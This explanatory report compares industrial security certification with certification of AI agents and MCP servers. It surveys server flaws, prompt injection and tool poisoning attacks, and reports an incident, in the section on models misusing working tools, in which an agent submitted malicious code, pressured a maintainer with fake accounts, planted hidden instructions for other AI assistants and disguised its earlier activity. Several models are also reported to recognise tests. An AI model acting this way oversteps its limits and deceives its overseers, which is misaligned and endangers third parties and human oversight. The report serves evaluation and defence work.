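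Even a perfect conformance test would check only whether the calendar server follows the protocol, such as whether it lists its tools in the right format and handles authorisation as prescribed. The protocol has no rules about calendars, so the test could not establish that "list_events" returns only events this user may see. It also wouldn't reveal whether the server sends copies of the events elsewhere.

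The registry, a public catalogue of MCP servers, opened as a preview in September 2025. Publishers must prove that they control the name under which they list a server, for example by logging in to the matching GitHub account or showing that they own a web domain. This makes it harder for a stranger to pose as a well-known company. The registry stores a description of each server and a pointer to its code, but leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to other directories.

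A check on names would not have stopped either attack on LiteLLM, since both malicious releases appeared under the real product's name. A registry listing is a reason to believe that a server comes from its stated publisher. It is not approval of the server's behaviour, although companies may take it that way because of the word "official".

### Standards and proposals still in preparation

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in early 2026, could eventually give certifiers a public standard to test against. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims for agents that people can adopt with confidence, that act securely for their users and that work with one another. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that NIST will support industry-led standards, encourage open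 protocols for agents, and research agent security and identity.

The early steps were requests for information, with comments due in March and April 2026 on securing agents, barriers to adoption and a concept paper about agent identity (Pillsbury, 2026). Pillsbury, a law firm, advises financial companies to take part because the resulting standards may influence purchasing requirements and regulators. Vendors that certify their agents before those standards exist may have to switch schemes later, as controller manufacturers did when CSA replaced EDSA.

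NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives companies guidance on handling AI risks but, as Zeltser points out, offers no direct route to certification. The draft profile on AI and cybersecurity that NIST released in 2025 is the same kind of guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 does lead to a certificate, but for the company's management of AI. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for it alongside AIUC-1, which covers the agent.

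The Financial Stability Board published draft practices for adopting AI in June 2026. In its submission, AIUC asks the Board to tell banks and other financial companies that a supplier's certificate does not show that a particular use of an agent is properly configured and controlled. Under AIUC's proposal, qualified people independent of the developers would review important or risky uses, examining the agent as the bank has set it up, with its actual tools, permissions and limits.

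The review would list the conditions under which the bank had approved the agent and the changes that call for another review. AIUC's list of such changes includes a new model, new instructions, a new tool, wider permissions and a higher transaction limit. This is stricter than Microsoft's rule about "significant changes", and it would cover the weeks between AIUC's quarterly tests. It would also cost more, and benefit AIUC, which sells such reviews, because each bank would need its own review, even of an agent that another bank had already reviewed in a slightly different set-up.

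The proposal also covers evidence. In several places, the Board's draft suggests that companies record an agent's reasoning, the text a model writes while working out what to do. AIUC objects that this text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. It recommends instead recording what the agent did, including each tool call with its inputs and results, the permissions used and any human approval. An investigator could then reconstruct how a wrongful refund happened without relying on the agent's explanation.

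AIUC-1 doesn't fully require certified agents to have complete logs that are protected from tampering. Logging the agent's activity and tool calls is a "should". Recording the whole chain of actions, with the inputs and results of every call, and protecting the log from tampering are each only a "may".

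## What have tests and incidents shown about agent tools so far?

Many public MCP servers have ordinary security flaws. In two surveys from 2026, 23 and 41 percent of the servers found on the internet let anyone use their tools without logging in. Prompt injection worked at least occasionally on all 13 models in a large public competition. An industrial robustness test would detect few of these problems, because the server usually keeps running normally while it does something harmful.

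### Flaws in the servers' code

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, analysed the source code of 10,121 servers offering 90,200 tools. Their program uses a language model to find the code behind each tool and suggest ways to misuse it, then applies fixed checks to discard implausible suggestions. It produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. They tried to reproduce 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 124, or 83 percent, so most of the other reports are probably real too. But the total does not show how many servers have a flaw, because one server can account for many reports.

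Almost a third of the reports involved several tools on the same server. In one, a server had a tool that ran commands but refused dangerous ones, and another that saved files. The first tool checked the text of the command but not the contents of any file the command would run, so dangerous commands could be saved to a file with the second tool and then run with the first. A reviewer who tested each tool separately could have passed both.

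Survey estimates of how common flaws are vary widely. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, ran a general-purpose code scanner on 1,899 open-source servers and found vulnerabilities in 7.2 percent, most often exposed passwords or keys. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You*, based on directory data from November 2025 to March 2026, reports security issues in 2,259 of 9,695 servers, or 23 percent, not counting servers whose only problem was missing authentication. The two teams used different tools and looked for different things, so the higher figure doesn't mean that servers got worse. TrendAI sells protection for AI software, which gives it a commercial reason to stress the risk.

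TrendAI also compared servers that directories had marked as verified with unverified ones, and the verified servers had nearly as many issues on average. Directories use "verified" loosely, and some check little more than who owns a server. The result shows that a badge alone is poor evidence of safe code, but it doesn't test a full security evaluation like Microsoft's.

Most of the flaws are types web developers have known about for decades. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 entries in the public CVE catalogue and confirmed that 24 were about MCP software. Most of the 24 were one of three kinds: command injection, in which a program runs part of its input as a command; path traversal, in which a tool reaches files outside its permitted folder; and remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on the server.

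The catalogue had only 24 confirmed entries in February 2026, while the surveys report thousands of problems. A scan for known vulnerabilities, like the one ISASecure requires, would therefore have missed most of those problems.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

An agent chooses tools by their descriptions, so a wrong description can mislead it even if nobody is attacking. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. The model flagged mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.9 percent, and 35 percent of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

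Some of the 1,907 flagged tools are probably false alarms. When the researchers checked the method on 400 real examples, 96 percent of its flags were right, but about half of the 400 were inconsistent. Inconsistent tools are much rarer among public servers, so probably more than 4 percent of the 1,907 flags are wrong.

The most common fault was a description that included features the code didn't have. This can be serious when the missing feature is a safeguard. One tool's description said it would ask for the user's approval before placing an order on a trading exchange, but the code placed the order immediately. Another tool's description said it converted PDF files locally, but the code uploaded them to an outside company. An agent handling a confidential contract could reasonably have chosen that tool because it seemed to keep the file on the user's computer.

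### Servers that anyone can call

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers. The team looked for possible servers with two search engines for internet-connected systems, then sent each one an MCP greeting to confirm what it was. Of the live servers, 41 percent had no authentication, 29 percent used a fixed token or key, and 30 percent used OAuth.

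In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found 640 servers in four scans in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. The headline result is that 91.8 percent lacked OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls all of these servers unauthenticated, but some may still require a key. Only one scan counted servers that required no credentials of any kind, and it found 106 out of 464, or 23 percent. About 70 percent of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' survey also lacked OAuth, so the two studies' results are closer than their headlines suggest.

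Some servers may not need a login, such as a public weather service with nothing to protect. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. Servers that can act on the computer they run on are more worrying. Padilla counted 687 tools that, judging by their names and descriptions, appeared to run system commands for anyone who called them, though some may not work as advertised.

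Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth in detail and found at least one flaw in how each server used it, 325 in total. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The most common ones, in 96.6 percent of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a program unknown to the server register itself automatically. These 119 servers may be worse than average, because strict company access controls kept the researchers from testing another 316. Still, the result resembles OT:ICEFALL, in which several industrial products had authentication that did not work.

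#### How MCP's rules on authentication changed

MCP began as a way to connect programs on the same computer, where the operating system already controls who can run what. Its developers added rules for remote servers in several steps. Zhou and colleagues describe the changes up to November 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation those of July 2026:

- **November 2024:** The first version does not require remote servers to authenticate anyone.
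- **March 2025:** OAuth 2.1 becomes the standard method for authentication over the web.
- **June 2025:** Servers must check that a token is meant for them and not for some other service. Clients get a standard way to find out which login service a server uses.
- **November 2025:** The specification introduces a preferred alternative to dynamic client registration, which it keeps mainly for older software.
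- **July 2026:** If a login response names the service that sent it, the client must check the name. The new version also makes clear that a client must not reuse one login service's credentials with another.

These rules apply to servers that use OAuth. Padilla and Zha and colleagues all describe OAuth as optional in MCP, so a server can follow the specification and still accept requests from anyone. Padilla wants MCP's software kits to turn authentication on by default, so that a server is protected even if its developer does nothing.

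It is unclear how many servers follow the July 2026 rules, but the record so far is not encouraging. Zhou and colleagues published their survey 14 months after OAuth entered the specification, and open servers were still the largest group. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects and classed more than half as abandoned or of little value. It also found that many clients still used a connection method that MCP had deprecated, and that adoption of the replacement was 27.9 percent. People may go on using abandoned servers that nobody is likely to update.

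### Fuzz testing when the caller is a language model

An Achilles test checks whether a controller freezes or slows down, but agent tools need a different definition of failure. Suppose a tool is meant to read files only from a project folder, and someone gets it to return a password file from elsewhere on the computer. The tool does this without crashing and reports success.

Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, built a fuzzer that gets its definition of failure from the tool's own description. It works roughly like this:

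1. A language model reads the description and chooses suitable checks from a fixed set of 74. For the file tool, one check is that it never leaves the project folder.
2. The fuzzer generates inputs that have the right format but that the tool ought to refuse or handle safely.
3. It calls the tool with these inputs for 60 seconds, usually more than 40 times a second.
4. Where possible, it watches which files, network addresses and commands the tool uses. Otherwise, it checks whether the tool accepted an input that it should have refused.

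The language model only selects checks and suggests inputs. Fixed rules, rather than a model, determine whether the tool has failed.

The researchers ran the fuzzer on 273 open-source servers with 3,405 tools. It reported 508 possible bugs, of which 253 remained after manual checking. These were spread over 118 servers (43 percent) and vary a lot in severity, and none required a crash. In 115 cases the tool repeated hostile text in its output, and in 58 a caller could insert false entries in its log. The 64 cases of path traversal and three of command injection are more serious.

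The fuzzer probably missed bugs in the tools it could not run properly. In one full run it executed only about 1,500 of the 3,405 tools. Many needed an account or a connected service. On a Google Workspace server, for example, only one tool worked without a Google login. Microsoft avoids much of this problem by requiring publishers to provide a test login.

The results also varied between runs. Three runs with the same settings found 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. A server could therefore pass a one-minute test and later fail the same test. The researchers also ran the fuzzer on eight tools for a full day. It reached new code in five of them after the first minute, but in none after about an hour, so a certifier could reduce this variation by testing for longer.

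Ananto and colleagues deliberately do not count a tool as faulty for doing its job. Another testing program reported a vulnerability when a tool for running scripts ran a script that read a system file. *ToFu* called the same tool more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because the tool is meant to run scripts. This approach avoids pointless alarms, but a dangerous tool can pass if its description is accurate. Achilles had a similar gap for valid but unauthorised commands.

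#### Faults that confuse the agent

The earlier *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tested tools for reliability, not security. It counted a failure when an ordinary request made the tool produce an error or led the agent to a wrong answer.

Researchers looked for wrong answers by asking for the same thing in different words. In their main example, an agent with a map tool found ten shops when asked for a supermarket near San Jose and none when asked for a grocery store. The documentation did not explain that the tool handled some words differently. A person might have tried another word, but the agent told the user there were no grocery stores.

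Milev and colleagues tested 32 tools from LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, and 35 they built themselves. *ToolFuzz* found 20 times as many failing requests as a language model asked to write test questions. A conventional fuzzer produced no realistic requests in several hours, because it generates random strings that can break a parser but that a user would never type.

#### Faults that need more than one tool

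*ToFu* tests one call at a time, so it misses faults that need a sequence of calls. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) tests whole agents and follows what happens when one tool's output becomes another's input. It found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular agents, and 83 percent of the vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. Together with Zha and colleagues' results, these findings are good evidence that testing tools separately is not enough.

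### Prompt injection through tool results

A tool can work correctly and still deliver an attack. For example, a calendar server might return an event title that contains a malicious instruction. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on the model and on the limits its scaffold enforces.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, put hostile instructions in the files and tool outputs that agents read during 40 tasks. A language model judged that an average of 19.6 percent of attacked runs were compromised across the models tested, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4 percent. GPT-5 often treated the hostile instruction as a step in its task. It finished the user's real task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the result might not have noticed anything wrong.

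A spending limit cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs short, which made it seem much safer, with a rate of 3.2 percent. The benchmark's creators warn against reading this figure as robustness. A buyer who saw only the score would not know that the runs had been cut short.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models from 2025. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email caused the assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

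Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison between models is not entirely fair, because most ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it on.

These rates could overstate the danger because the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that real attackers usually lack. The rates could also understate it, since a real attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently had a 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

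Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests, includes success rates for repeated injection attacks. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A single injection rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret without the setting, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

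Later models have improved. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. But one benchmark doesn't show how well the model would resist prompt injection with another company's tools and permissions.

#### Hostile tool descriptions

Attackers can also put instructions in a tool's description, which is called tool poisoning. Hasan and colleagues used a scanner, mcp-scan, and found signs of this on 5.5 percent of the servers they studied. The true share could be higher. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers built 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and mcp-scan flagged only four. All four had poisoned descriptions, but the scanner missed the other six servers in that category, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a server is safe.

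### Incidents

Researchers have documented far more flaws in MCP servers than cases of harm. In one of the clearest cases, Zhou and colleagues' survey turned up a company's MCP server that was meant for internal use but had been put on the internet without a login. Anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers reported the problem, and it received an entry in the CVE catalogue. It is unclear whether anyone else had found the server first.

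Three servers damaged the testers' own computer while Ananto and colleagues were fuzzing. One, UltimateCoderMCP, deleted files outside its workspace. Another closed terminal sessions that did not belong to it, and a third started new processes without limit. The servers did not have to be malicious to do this, and an agent that sent the same inputs by mistake could have caused the same damage on a user's computer.

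Neither case involved a known attacker. The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 did, but LiteLLM is not an MCP server.

### What an industrial robustness test could detect

The table sorts the findings into four groups by what goes wrong and shows which of them an Achilles-style test could detect. Many misleading descriptions are honest mistakes, but they are in the same group as hostile text because both are text the model may rely on.

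| Group | Examples | Would the test detect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed input | Crashes, runaway processes, tools that leave their permitted folder | Only if the server stops working or slows down |
| Missing access control | Servers with no login, flawed OAuth | No, because the tools work normally for whoever calls them |
| Hostile text | Prompt injection, poisoned or misleading descriptions | No, because the server delivers the text correctly |
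| Changes after approval | A malicious new version, a tool that changes its description | No, because the test covers only the version that the tester had |

Denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker make a server unavailable, are a small part of the problem. They made up 490 of the 4,982 issues that TrendAI counted, or about 10 percent. The share would be lower if TrendAI had included the servers whose only problem was missing authentication. Denial-of-service flaws still matter to a company that depends on a server, and independent researchers may not be able to look for them. Padilla didn't test for them because the servers were in use. A certifier with the publisher's permission could run the tests on a separate copy.

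The monitors in an Achilles test would not detect much of what researchers have found, even with malformed messages. Padilla sent faulty protocol messages to 414 live servers, and 52 mishandled them, for instance by replying with internal file paths instead of a standard error code. *MCPGuard* (2026) describes a similar test on 32 public servers from companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted two kinds of invalid information in the opening exchange. When the researchers requested data using a malformed identifier, 15 of the 21 servers that supported the request rejected it, five looked for the data and found nothing, and one accepted it.

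The 32 servers kept running, so an Achilles test would have passed them, as it would pass a controller that sent wrong error codes. The results don't show that these servers are easy to attack, since accepting an invalid web address may be harmless.

Changes made after approval are the least documented problem, because most surveys examine each server only once. Padilla's software checked for unannounced changes by comparing each server's list of tools at two moments, either about 30 seconds apart or before and after a call. The total of 47 servers combines those that changed with those whose descriptions were hostile from the start, so it does not show how many changed. The check would also miss a publisher who waited a week before making a change. Scans three days apart did show that the market is unstable, since 193 of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July had disappeared by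 24 July. Some may have come back at a new address with the same code, and a certificate tied to the old address would not have helped a buyer recognise them.

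## Which lessons carry over to agent interfaces, and where does the comparison fail?

Most gaps in industrial certificates have a counterpart in agent certificates. The comparison fails mainly because a language model selects an agent's actions, whereas a controller follows its program. The table shows what the four programmes publish about their requirements. The ISASecure entry describes CSA, the component certificate introduced in 2019.

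| | Achilles | ISASecure CSA | Microsoft | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One controller | One component and its maker's development process | One MCP server and its tools | One agent in a typical configuration |
| Malformed-input test | Yes, the main purpose | The manufacturer tests, and the laboratory audits the records | Unusual scenarios for some servers | Vendors should validate tool calls |
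| Access-control check | None | The laboratory checks for required functions, with more at higher levels | Servers need a login method, and reviewers look at security | An auditor examines permissions, and testers try to exceed them |
| Attempt by skilled attackers | None | Not required of the laboratory | Adversarial scenarios for some servers | Adversarial scenarios at least every quarter |
| Limit to a version | One firmware version | One version, but updates keep the certificate | New tools and "significant changes" need resubmission | None between quarterly tests |
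| Publication of failures | No | No, the public list has only passes | None mentioned | No public list, but a vendor may share its report |

Both agent programmes include adversarial testing, which neither industrial programme requires of its evaluators. Microsoft also expects publishers to give each server only the access it needs and to keep records that allow an audit. None of the four programmes routinely publishes the names of products that failed.

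### Bad input and unauthorised commands

A controller that handles malformed traffic without failing may still execute valid commands from anyone. The Tricon passed Achilles Level 1 even though its engineering protocol required no authentication, and the Triton attackers later used that protocol. Similarly, an MCP server can run for years without crashing while exposing customer records to unauthorized users.

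Input handling and access control are harder to separate in agent tools. If an oddly written file path lets a tool reach files outside its permitted folder, the caller gains access it should not have. A fuzz test that checks for this, as *ToFu* does, therefore covers part of access control, but it doesn't establish whether the caller should have been able to use the tool at all.

Authentication also provides less assurance for an agent than for a controller. Suppose a stranger sends a calendar invitation whose title is an instruction to delete Friday's meetings, and the user's agent deletes them. The request comes from the user's own agent with a valid login, and nothing in it shows that a stranger wrote the instruction. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act through people's existing accounts, argues that certification should examine whether an agent stays within its authorised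 limits and leaves a record that someone can review. The agent in this example would fail that evaluation even though every login check worked.

### What the scope leaves out

ISASecure's old laboratory test covered six basic protocols, so it could not have found the crashes in the Experion C300's proprietary protocol. An agent's scope has more parts, including its tools, permissions and task. *Delegation Rights* proposes making certification specific to the task. Permission to compare products in a shop should not let an agent pay for one, and permission to summarise messages should not let it send them.

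Evidence from testing one configuration applies to others to some extent. When a manufacturer repaired its protocol stack to pass Achilles, plants with other settings got the repair too. The rule that a certificate is worth no more than its scope is therefore too strict if taken literally. It would make most agent certificates nearly worthless, because an agent with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible sets of tools, and few customers will use exactly the set that the evaluators tested.

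This is a fair point about the product's quality, but it doesn't help a customer whose agent has a payment tool that nobody tested. Evidence about the tested tools can make the vendor seem more competent without showing what the agent will do with the untested one.

### Functions that exist and functions that work

An evaluator could have recorded that WinCC OA had authentication, even though an attacker could bypass the password check by using a different program. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rating for AI agents that separates documented safeguards from demonstrated ones. One of its precedents is the Common Criteria, which keeps the grade for how rigorously evaluators examined a product separate from the security functions its maker claims.

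The rating applies to one released version of an agent. Language models rate 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent stops a run from continuing forever, on a scale from 0 to 3. The strength of the evidence is graded separately, from documentation (lowest) to independent testing (highest). Fixed rules then turn the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 "stripes". An agent cannot get more than two stripes unless its safety behaviour appears in actual runs.

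Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public agents, using only their code and documentation, so none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 got no definite level because the models had not seen the necessary files. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed the evidence shown.

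The drop from 27 of 30 to 11 of 22 is a warning for any scheme in which the vendor selects the evidence. We can infer less from it about the agents themselves, because Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results and have not yet validated the levels.

Reading a safeguard's code is sometimes more conclusive than testing it. If the scaffold compares every refund with a $100 limit before sending it, a competent reader may be able to confirm this from a few lines of code. Testing the limit with a thousand refunds would leave more doubt. But if the limit is only an instruction to the model, there is no such code to read.

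### Certificates and versions

Siemens obtained five Achilles certificates for successive firmware versions of one S7-1500 controller, because each certificate applied only to the version tested. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that limiting a certificate to one version is not strict enough now that AI agents can search for flaws cheaply. A product can pass every check and become easy to exploit a week later without being changed.

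He criticizes the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. He argues that "known" means little if an attacker can find a new flaw for about $100 an attempt. He also cites an analysis of 3,549 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits, in which the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. That sample includes only flaws that have an exploit, so it doesn't show that attackers exploit most flaws immediately.

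Mayoral-Vilches concludes that only continuous security run by AI agents can keep up, and his company, Alias Robotics, develops such agents. His argument is strongest against certificates that depend on a list of known flaws. It is weaker against a finding such as "this controller authenticates engineering commands", which can remain true when attackers get better tools. Evaluators can also use the same AI to look for flaws before they issue a certificate.

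For agents, though, the older problem of version changes is already severe. A vendor that releases a new version every week would rarely have a valid certificate if every change voided it. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a compromise between requiring recertification after every change and ISASecure's rule that updated products keep their certificates.

### Who pays and who publishes

Gujarat's pollution auditors reported more truthfully after researchers changed how they were chosen, paid and checked. Vendors choose and pay their AIUC-1 auditors, as Gujarat's plants did before the change, although AIUC runs the technical tests.

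*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes certification as a way for insurers to decide quickly which agents to cover. The paper's preferred standard requires agents to reach certain test scores, which insurers could use to estimate risk. Insurers could be more demanding than the vendor's customers, because an insurer that relies on a misleading score may have to pay for the resulting losses.

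But an insurer's interests differ from the customer's. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a lapsed certificate can also give an insurer contractual grounds to refuse a claim, as already happens with ISO 27001 in cyber insurance. Customers could then have neither a safe agent nor the compensation they expected.

The main argument against publishing failures is that it alerts attackers to flaws and discourages vendors from submitting weak products, which most need testing. The argument is strong for industrial controllers because a flaw can remain in a plant for years after the manufacturer releases a fix. It is weaker for hosted tools because the publisher can often repair a tool for every customer at once. A certifier could wait for that repair and then publish the failure with little extra risk.

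### Purchasing requirements

Buyers' requirements may be the quickest way to improve a product that fails simple tests. Within two years of Achilles' launch, six manufacturers had certified products, and large buyers such as Shell were starting to require the certificate.

This history supports the claim that requirements can work quickly, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody compared manufacturers that faced the requirements with similar ones that didn't.

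Agent vendors may respond to the same pressure from buyers. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser writes that the clearest reason for a vendor to seek the certificate would be that buyers ask for it. Microsoft can apply even more pressure, because a publisher needs Microsoft's certification to reach all Copilot users.

Such requirements would not reach many MCP servers, however, because open-source servers are free to download and their authors may have no customers to lose. Plant owners had more influence because they bought expensive equipment from a few manufacturers. A requirement from large companies could therefore improve the commercial products they buy but leave thousands of abandoned servers unchanged.

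### Ordinary language has no grammar to test against

Wurldtech could generate millions of tests because a network protocol has a grammar, which separates correct messages from faulty ones. MCP messages also have a formal structure, so testers can fuzz them. But a tool's description is ordinary text inside the message, and any sentence is allowed there. "Check the user's calendar first" is equally well formed in a travel-booking tool, where it is useful advice, and in a currency converter, where it may be an attempt to get at private data.

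*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) traces tool poisoning to this feature of MCP. Testers who look for hostile descriptions have to rely on collections of examples. One benchmark, MCPTox, has 1,312 malicious cases involving 353 tools, and its attacks succeeded 72.8 percent of the time against o1-mini, an older OpenAI model. The result is useful, but nobody can calculate what share of all possible hostile descriptions those cases represent. Wurldtech could at least use a grammar to define the set from which it drew its tests.

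Evaluators can still write exact rules about an agent's actions. Acharya and Gupta model an agent's tool calls as steps from one state to the next, then define properties that every sequence should have, including, roughly, that private data stay where they belong and that the agent never exceeds its privileges. Software could check that no calendar entry went to an outside address, and it would not need to interpret the sentence that prompted the call.

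Acharya and Gupta estimate that their full design would, in theory, cover 91 percent of the attack types they list, compared with at most 34 percent for any existing defence. For rules about actions to work, someone has to specify which actions are acceptable, which is difficult when an agent's job is as open-ended as "handle my email".

### Tools that are safe alone

A tool that reads files and a tool that sends email can each be harmless on its own. But an attacker who can influence an agent with both may get it to email a private file to a stranger. Testing the tools separately would find nothing wrong, because each does what its documentation says.

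Industrial certification partly addresses the risks of combining components. ISASecure evaluated Emerson's DeltaV as a whole system, with named components and firewalls, and AIUC-1 likewise tests an agent together with its tools. But a plant rarely redesigns its control system, while an office worker may be able to connect a new MCP server to an agent in a few minutes. Ten servers with five tools each give an agent 1,225 possible pairs of tools, and some attacks need three or more tools.

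Combinations of tools are also becoming more dangerous, because more tools can change things outside the agent. Acharya and Gupta cite Stein's study of 177,436 tools, in which the share that could do this rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Tools that change after approval

Unlike a controller's firmware, a hosted tool can change without its users installing anything. Acharya and Gupta describe how a publisher can change a tool after the user approves it, return to an older version with known flaws, or gradually expand its powers. None of the three MCP security benchmarks they compare fully covers any of these changes.

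The model can change too. Naik and colleagues include silent changes to the model by its provider among the failures that are new to agents. A company could keep its tools, instructions and permissions exactly as the evaluators tested them, and its agent could still behave differently.

### When a model misuses tools that work

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, although nobody had told it to and no attacker had tricked it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of the agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, at the time.

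The task was to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's August 2026 incident report explains that the testers deliberately gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's limits, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5.

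The most serious sequence went roughly like this:

1. The agent researched the people who maintained a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
2. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code.
3. It created fake accounts and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change.
4. It left hidden instructions intended for other people's AI coding assistants.
5. When someone challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

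The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI notes that some agents had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by permitted means. But agents also went outside the limits in some runs where they had the information they needed.

An industrial robustness test of the tools would have found nothing wrong. The agent had created the GitHub account, so its login was valid, and GitHub accepted its well-formed submission. Access limits could have helped, because the agent needed open internet access to reach GitHub. But coding agents often need GitHub for ordinary work, so vendors can't always remove the tool that makes the harm possible.

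#### Why did the model do it?

During the attack, Mythos 5 treated the people it was targeting as simulated characters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They inserted up to 16 statements into the summary of earlier work that the model had when it was about to submit the code. These statements indicated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the internet was real. The researchers then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that nobody could be harmed.

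When the summary included all 16 statements, Mythos 5 attacked in every observed run. But when asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they gave the right answer when asked. A certifier who questioned the model about its limits would have got good answers but learned little about its behaviour. This is like checking that a controller has a password prompt without trying to bypass it.

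Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's reasoning favoured conclusions that let it continue with the task. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers routinely use such files. The researchers could not establish the cause because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

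They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Four other models did so in between 0.3 and 8 percent, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When Mythos 5 did not try, the usual reason was a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an email account. This suggests that limits outside the model help prevent such attempts. AISI (2026) likewise concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

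### The same input can lead to different actions

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary to tell the model not to attack. The model still attacked in three of 25 runs. If the true rate is 12 percent, a tester would have an 88 percent chance of seeing no attack in one run and a 28 percent chance of seeing none in ten.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical way to certify AI, contrasts this kind of uncertainty with aviation. There, evaluators can check deterministic code systematically against its requirements, and a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Trials alone could never establish such a low rate for an agent. As a rule of thumb, 300 independent runs without a failure support a claim of a failure rate below about 1 percent, so a claim of one in a billion would take about three billion runs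 without a failure.

Aircraft makers can't run that many trials either. They also depend on a strict development process that lets them trace each part of the software back to a requirement. A language model's developers can't trace its learned behaviour this way. Even 300 runs without a failure are little evidence that an agent will withstand an attacker who searches for the one input that works.

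Repeated trials may also mislead because a model, unlike a controller, can recognise a test. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never delivered the malicious code in AISI's simulated tasks, but they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the task was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended). Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its actions may not reflect what it would do with real tools.

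### Is certification premature?

Several official bodies doubt that the methods for evaluating agents are ready. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other agencies, warns organisations to anticipate what could go wrong before they adopt agents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it also advises them to plan for unexpected behaviour from agents until standards and evaluation methods improve. The guidance still supports evaluation, and recommends adversarial testing and checks on outside components.

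*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a coding agent sold as networked software must meet the cybersecurity requirements of both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Separate groups are writing the standards for the two laws, and no published document shows how the two sets of requirements correspond. A vendor certified against one draft today may have to repeat much of the work.

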